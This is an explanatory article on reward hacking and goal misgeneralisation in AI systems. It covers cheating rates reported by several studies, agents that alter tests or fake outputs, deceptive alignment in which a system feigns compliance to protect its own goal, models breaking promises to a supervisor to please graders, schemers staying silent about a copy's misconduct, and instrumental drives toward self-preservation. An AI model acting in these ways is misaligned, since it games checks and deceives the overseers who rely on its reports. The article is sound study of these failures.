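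In 62% of the hacks in Terminal Wrench, the model passed the tests without doing the work; in 29% it made up the expected output, and in 23% it kept to the letter of the instructions but not their purpose. These proportions depend on the researchers' instructions and on which tasks had weak tests. In RH-Detect, 72% of the rows are multiple-choice items, so its size is weak evidence of how common any behaviour is. Of the 5,021 longer examples that Quan and colleagues used to compare detectors, 2,261 concern writing style and only 43 concern interference with the environment.

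The category names don't match across schemes. When an agent changes a test so that its own code passes, Thaman calls it "tampering", while Wang and colleagues call it exploiting the environment. Quan and colleagues call changing the test "evaluation gaming", but changing the code that computes the reward "reward tampering". Their deception category covers concealment, which can accompany any of the others. Adding up counts from different schemes would therefore give a meaningless total.

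Detection is harder in long records of work. In the TRACE study, the best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it could compare several records and 45% when it saw each record alone, on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. Bercovich and colleagues found that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate caught 82% of hacks when it could read the agents' reasoning, but 44% when it saw only their actions.

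### How often current models cheat

The latest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports further results.

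The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks earlier in the year. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often each model cheated over 475 runs.

| Test | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
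| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| AISI | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| AISI | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

The two sets of figures don't show that cheating declined during 2026, because the tests were different. AISI counted as cheating any shortcut that went outside a task's scope or broke its rules. Its tasks involved breaking into computer systems, while Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary jobs.

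Differences within each test are more informative. Results in Gray Swan's test vary far too much for capability alone to explain, and two of the strongest models in the table cheated least. The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that AISI concluded training methods substantially affect cheating.

Thaman found similar evidence by comparing two DeepSeek models with the same initial training. The model later trained mainly to imitate example answers cheated in 0.6% of runs, while the one trained by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

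A model that rarely cheats on easy tasks may cheat more often on harder ones. When Thaman made honest solutions more laborious but left the opportunities to cheat unchanged, all 13 models cheated more often. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the harder ones, though increases this small could be due to chance.

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

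### Matching exploits to causes

The table below shows ways in which each of five possible errors in a reward could lead to each of four common exploits. Researchers have not documented all of these ways.

| Exploit | Wrong weight | Wrong measure | Wrong scope | Misread feedback | Conflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Detail counts too much against brevity | Length replaces thoroughness | Raters saw only fairly short answers | A hurried guess passes for a taste for length | Extra reasoning earns reward for the answer it might lead to |
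| Sycophancy | Politeness outweighs truth | Approval replaces helpfulness | Ratings stop before the user acts on the advice | A rater's false belief passes for a wish to hear it | Gaining trust earns reward even if no good advice follows |
| Stalling on a subgoal | The bonus for progress is too large | Activity replaces progress | Scoring stops before the task ends | Hope of later success passes for liking the current step | Every moment near the goal earns part of the goal's value |
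| Altered tests | Passing outweighs the rule against tampering | Passing tests replaces working code | Checks cover the program but not the test files | A rater who saw only the result passes for one who saw the changes | Does not apply |

A reward model that misreads people's foresight can belong in both columns, because "misread feedback" describes where an error came from and "conflation" describes what the reward contains.

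Conflation doesn't apply to altered tests because a passed test is a sign of working code, not a means to it. Having a queen helps a chess player win, but passing a test doesn't make a program work. An agent rewarded for a sign has an incentive to fake it, while an agent rewarded for a means has an incentive to collect it without going on to the goal. This affects the repair, since hiding the tests can make a sign harder to fake but wouldn't stop an agent from pursuing a real means instead of the goal.

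The evidence most strongly suggests that verbosity comes from a wrong measure, which a reward model learns from raters' shortcuts. If the only fault were too much weight on length, a suitable length penalty should fix it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. Correcting for length in these methods didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Length seems to be one of several features that a policy can exploit, so the policy can still exploit the others after length is corrected for.

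Sycophancy is harder to assign to one column. A rater who knows the truth but enjoys agreement gives accurate feedback about the wrong thing, so a separate check on accuracy would help. A rater who is mistaken would mark down a correct answer however the question was worded, so better-informed raters would help here, though not necessarily in the first case.

Stalling on a subgoal looks most like conflation, but the behaviour alone doesn't prove it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a small grid where a boat is meant to go round a circuit and earns reward for entering certain cells. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells. Its hidden score, which reflects real progress, averaged 12.7, compared with 48.4 for a Qwen model that completed laps.

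The Qwen model also earned more of the visible reward than GPT-5-mini, 24.1 against 9.4, so the loop wasn't a good way to exploit the faulty reward. GPT-5-mini appears to have stuck with the first behavior that earned reward, probably in part because the prompt didn't state the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on the visible reward, and the gap between visible and hidden scores widened as the models became fixed on strategies that earned reward early.

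### Exploits with no faulty reward behind them

Some exploits fit none of the five columns, and noise is one reason. A reward model can have the right measures, weights and scope and still overrate some answers by chance, because it learned from a limited sample. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then favours the overrated ones, as in the regressional variant.

A sound reward can also fail if the environment is faulty, and *AI Finds A Way* treats this as a separate problem from a flawed reward. Thaman's results show how much the environment can matter. The grading program recomputes the right answers where the agent can't reach them, so a run can be both correct and dishonest. Restricting which files agents could open cut cheating by 37% on its own, without changing that grading. Combined with stricter checks and other protections, it reduced the cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while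 the success rate barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%).

Whether the original reward was at fault depends on what the designer wanted. If only the answer matters, an agent that finds it in a stray file has done nothing wrong. If the task is meant to show that the agent can work the answer out, the reward has too narrow a scope, because it ignores how the agent got the answer. Removing the file solves the problem either way, and is often easier than writing a reward that distinguishes working out the answer from finding it.

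Thaman's agents were finished models that weren't training on the benchmark's scores, and their instructions didn't mention how they would be evaluated. They had the opportunity to exploit a weakness in the scoring, but they can't have learned to do so from the benchmark. That tendency must come from earlier training or from the way a model reasons about the task. Çağatan and Zhao point out that developers keep the training recipes of leading models private, so outsiders can't isolate what the rewards in that training contributed.

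## Correct rewards and wrongly learned goals

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a reward function rewarding means as if they were ends. A trained system can learn to treat a means as an end even when its reward function is free of this error. Training on a correct reward strengthens behaviour that achieves the goal, but the same behaviour often achieves something else too, and the system may learn to pursue that instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It shows up in new situations, where the system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

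### Gathering keys and running past coins

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. In one, an agent moves through randomly generated mazes that contain keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by fetching every key it saw.

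The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because it succeeded more often at collecting them than at opening chests.

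Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a game in which an agent dodges obstacles and enemies and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

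In training, running right was a means of reaching the coin, but it stopped being one when the coin was moved. By contrast, keys still open chests in the test mazes, and the agent's mistake is to keep collecting them after it has enough.

A further test showed that one agent can contain two different wrong goals. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable. The part of the network that estimates value gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the part that chooses actions kept the agent moving through it in all 114 cases.

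Langosco and colleagues' formal definition separates a wrongly learned goal from incompetence. It requires that the agent earn little reward in the new environment, and that its path be more probable for something pursuing a goal than for something following an arbitrary fixed rule. On a small grid, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had a 7% probability.

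*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure for any learning system, whether or not the system has desires or represents a goal internally. The failure occurs when a system is capable of the intended goal in a new situation, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well, but its behaviour instead achieves another goal that also fitted its behaviour in training.

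One of their examples again involves a means to an end, in this case a shield. An agent on a grid earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster hits it. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but a shield destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The researchers trained one agent in 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth fetching. In 200-step episodes, agents often destroyed all the monsters early, after which shields had no use. The agent trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting them at the expense of apples, though it still ate some apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

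### Systems that only look aligned

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) classifies ways a trained system can appear to share its training objective. It covers systems that search internally for actions that score well on an objective of their own. They call such a system pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not everywhere.

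| Type | What the system pursues | Why it does well in training | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect alignment | Sweeping dusty floors | Sweeping leaves the floor clean | It scatters the dust so that it can sweep again |
| Instrumental alignment | Dust in its vacuum cleaner | Cleaning the floor is the easiest way to get dust | It vacuums the soil out of a potted plant |
| Suboptimality alignment | As little matter in existence as possible | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | It learns the truth and stops cleaning |
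| Approximate alignment | An inexact copy of the training objective | The copy is close enough | It errs where the copy is inaccurate |

In side-effect alignment, pursuing the learned goal brings about the intended one. The sweeping robot aims to sweep, and this cleans the floor as a side effect. In instrumental alignment, the intended goal is a means to the learned one, as when the dust-collecting robot cleans the floor in order to collect dust. An agent that gathers keys has taken an instrumental goal for its end, but despite the names it belongs under side-effect alignment, because collecting keys leads to open chests and not the reverse. It fits the scheme only loosely, since nobody has shown that it searches internally for ways to get keys. Langosco and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralisation doesn't require such a search.

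Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training may fail to separate a means from its end. Suppose pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights it, and the reward depends on the lamp. A system whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is to light the lamp. The delay before the reward is evidence that the lamp matters, but training selects systems by their behaviour, so it does not favour a system that has drawn this conclusion.

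Pursuing the means can also save effort. It is much simpler for a child to dislike pain than to care only about spreading its genes and have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, a form of instrumental alignment in which a system serves the training objective to protect its own. In their toy example, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Over five episodes, training can change the agent only after the first and second. If the agent goes to B at once, training changes its objective and it reaches B only that one time. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent would reason this way only if its objective extended beyond the current episode, it understood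 how training selects it, and it expected that training would eventually stop threatening to change it.

### Scoring the new behaviour with the training reward

An agent's score on its training reward distinguishes a wrongly learned goal from a faulty reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that the score is high when the behaviour results from a misspecified reward and low when it results from a misgeneralised goal.

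Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, and an agent that collects every key has time to open only two chests. One developer trained such an agent with a reward of 1 for each chest opened. Another trained one with a reward model that had learned to also give 1 for each key collected.

| Behaviour | Reward for chests only | Reward for keys and chests |
|---|---|---|
| Takes three keys, opens three chests | 3 | 6 |
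| Takes ten keys, opens two chests | 2 | 12 |

The same behaviour loses a point under the chest-only reward and gains six under the reward for keys and chests. The first developer should train the agent in more varied mazes, as the coin and shield experiments suggest. The second developer should repair the reward model, since training in mazes with more keys would only strengthen the habit. By this test, the Atari agent that stayed on a ladder had a faulty reward, because its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed.

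The test works only where the two goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the goal of opening chests with one that also rewards keys. In most mazes with three keys and ten chests, an agent pursuing either goal opens chests. When there are ten keys and three chests, an agent pursuing the goal that also rewards keys takes long detours in most mazes.

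Langosco and colleagues' definition also needs a standard for what counts as a poor score, but Marklund and colleagues note that it doesn't supply one. The key gatherer's score of 2 is poor only compared with the 3 it could have earned. If it had time to open the last chest, it would earn 3, and only the delay would count against it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both errors can occur in the same system. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per chest and 0.1 per key. An agent that takes ten keys and opens two chests scores 3.0, while the direct route scores 3.3. The reward should not count keys, but the agent does poorly even by that reward. A developer who corrected the reward but kept training only in mazes with few keys could still get an agent that hoards keys.

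The errors can also be hard to tell apart because a reward model is itself a trained system. If people judged only mazes in which every key was useful, their choices might fit a model that rewards keys just as well as they fit one that rewards chests. A reward model that learned to reward keys would have misgeneralised from correct feedback, and an agent trained on it would then have a misspecified reward. The error counts as misgeneralisation if one is trying to repair the reward model, and as misspecification if one is trying to repair the agent.

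### Which goal a system learns

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in what agents learn. They trained 108 agents to walk to an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Each agent was later tested on 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. Its choices were fairly coherent. A model that gave each object a single score predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

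Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, agents favoured it more strongly and developed a weaker preference for the second object's new feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one test, where an agent trained to find a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young's method can predict preferences from an agent's training history in their mazes, but the conflicting results on shape and colour suggest that such predictive rules may not carry over easily to other environments.

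Language models can also learn wrong goals from correct examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about sums with two unknown numbers, in which the model asked the user for both numbers before answering. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Asking is a means of finding missing information, but the model always asked before answering in the examples, so they were also consistent with asking a question whether or not information was missing.

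*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained by reward on questions whose correct answer was always in position A. The reward was right each time, but the model learned to choose position A, a sign of the right answer rather than a way to find it. The habit carried over to data it had never trained on, and its answers no longer followed from its reasoning. Moving the right answers to other positions would reveal the error, because a model that kept choosing A would then earn little reward.

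### Whether trained systems pursue reward

A system might also learn to pursue reward itself. Alex Turner argued against assuming that it will in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust a network, strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action. An agent rewarded for eating pizza may therefore come to pursue pizza. Turner calls the agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward. The essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the environment.

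*When is reward ever the optimization target* replies that such a method can still produce a network that models its environment and plans to get reward, just as evolution, which doesn't plan, produced people who do. This is a good objection to the idea that a simple training method must produce a simple agent. But the analogy also supports Turner's view, because people plan for food and love far more than for the number of their descendants, which evolution selects for.

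Reward-seeking is more plausible in language models because they learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already has some tendency to work out what a grader will score highly, reinforcement learning can strengthen that tendency. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022.

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. To measure this, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and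 the other learned the reverse.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, though it couldn't complete its task without that tool. The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if graders reward finishing | Broke the promise if graders reward honesty |
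|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually kept its promise when it believed that graders wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, so it wasn't simply determined to finish. The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. A separate test measured how far a model followed graders' supposed taste in coding style over a rival authority's. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack rewards raised this measure from 33 to 86 points.

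These results count against a strong reading of Turner's claim, but they don't show that the models would give up any task for reward. In one example from the team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for an odd number, stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. This comes close to the choice about pizza, but the researchers picked the transcript by hand, and Turner's definition requires an agent to choose this way reliably. The finished o3 may also behave differently, since the tested versions had no safety training.

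Other evidence shows that models notice graders, but it is less clear about their goals. Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which some o3 versions often looked for the grading script and read it. They also report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

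When the grader is present and accurate, a model that pursues the grader's approval scores as well as one that pursues the intended goal, so the training reward can't be used to identify the reward-seeker. The o3 study avoids this problem by using documents that make the grader and the developer appear to disagree.

### Reward as an end or as a means

A model might pursue reward for its own sake, or it might pursue reward to avoid being changed, so that it can pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish these two motives, because a model with either one follows the grader.

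Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may favour models that seek reward as an end in itself. A model that seeks reward as a means, which the essay calls a schemer, has to keep checking whether reward still serves its long-term goal. During training it always does, so the checking never changes the model's behaviour and may gradually disappear. By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues argue that once a deceptive system cooperates fully with training, its own objective hardly affects its behaviour, so training can do little to change that objective. Both arguments are theoretical predictions about the effects of training and don't rest on experiments.

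To tell the motives apart, Redwood Research suggests that developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated system. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum. A schemer should decline, since developers who saw it misbehave might not deploy it. However, the model may not believe the offer, and developers who train against bad results may teach it not to.

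The difference matters when a model monitors a copy of itself. A model that cares only about its own current reward gains nothing by hiding the copy's misconduct, so it would probably report the misconduct, at least while people can still recognise it. A schemer may share the copy's long-term goal and so have a reason to stay silent.

### Instrumental goals as features to manage

A system can cause trouble with instrumental goals even if it has learned the right end and values the means only as means. Fourie argues that developers should expect such goals and manage them instead of trying to eliminate them. The argument rests on Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, or what a given end requires. Building a house, for example, requires bricks and beams. Similarly, a system with a long task and scarce resources may have to acquire more, even though no designer asked it to.

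Fourie adds that some such behaviour arises by accident, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays a debt. This can happen, for example, when a system receives an input unlike its training data. Fourie concludes that developers can't remove instrumental goals the way they remove software bugs, because some follow from the task and others from combinations of causes that nobody could fully foresee.

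The key gatherer shows a limit of this argument. Opening three chests requires only three keys, so hypothetical necessity doesn't explain why the agent collects seven more. Fourie could call the surplus an accident of training, but researchers removed similar accidents by moving a few coins and lengthening some episodes. Even if nobody can prevent every such accident, it may be wrong to accept a particular one.

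A means can also be useful without being necessary. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defends the view that many goals give an AI system a reason to weaken human control, but reports a philosophical objection by Gallow. Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards some instrumental choices, and that such an agent has at most an even chance of promoting its own survival. Because the size of this bias is unknown, it is a weaker basis for policy than a necessity would be.

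Clark also concedes that the argument doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences. For some pairs of options, such agents neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good. Thornley has proposed deliberately building agents this way so that they will accept being shut down. If the design works, developers could remove at least one instrumental goal, avoiding shutdown, instead of managing it.

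Fourie's own practical advice raises a similar doubt. It includes having systems plan over shorter periods, which makes acquiring resources and self-preservation less necessary. This may count as managing those goals, but it works by removing the conditions that make them useful, so they are not inevitable in every AI system. But a system that plans only an hour ahead is poorly suited to a project that takes months.
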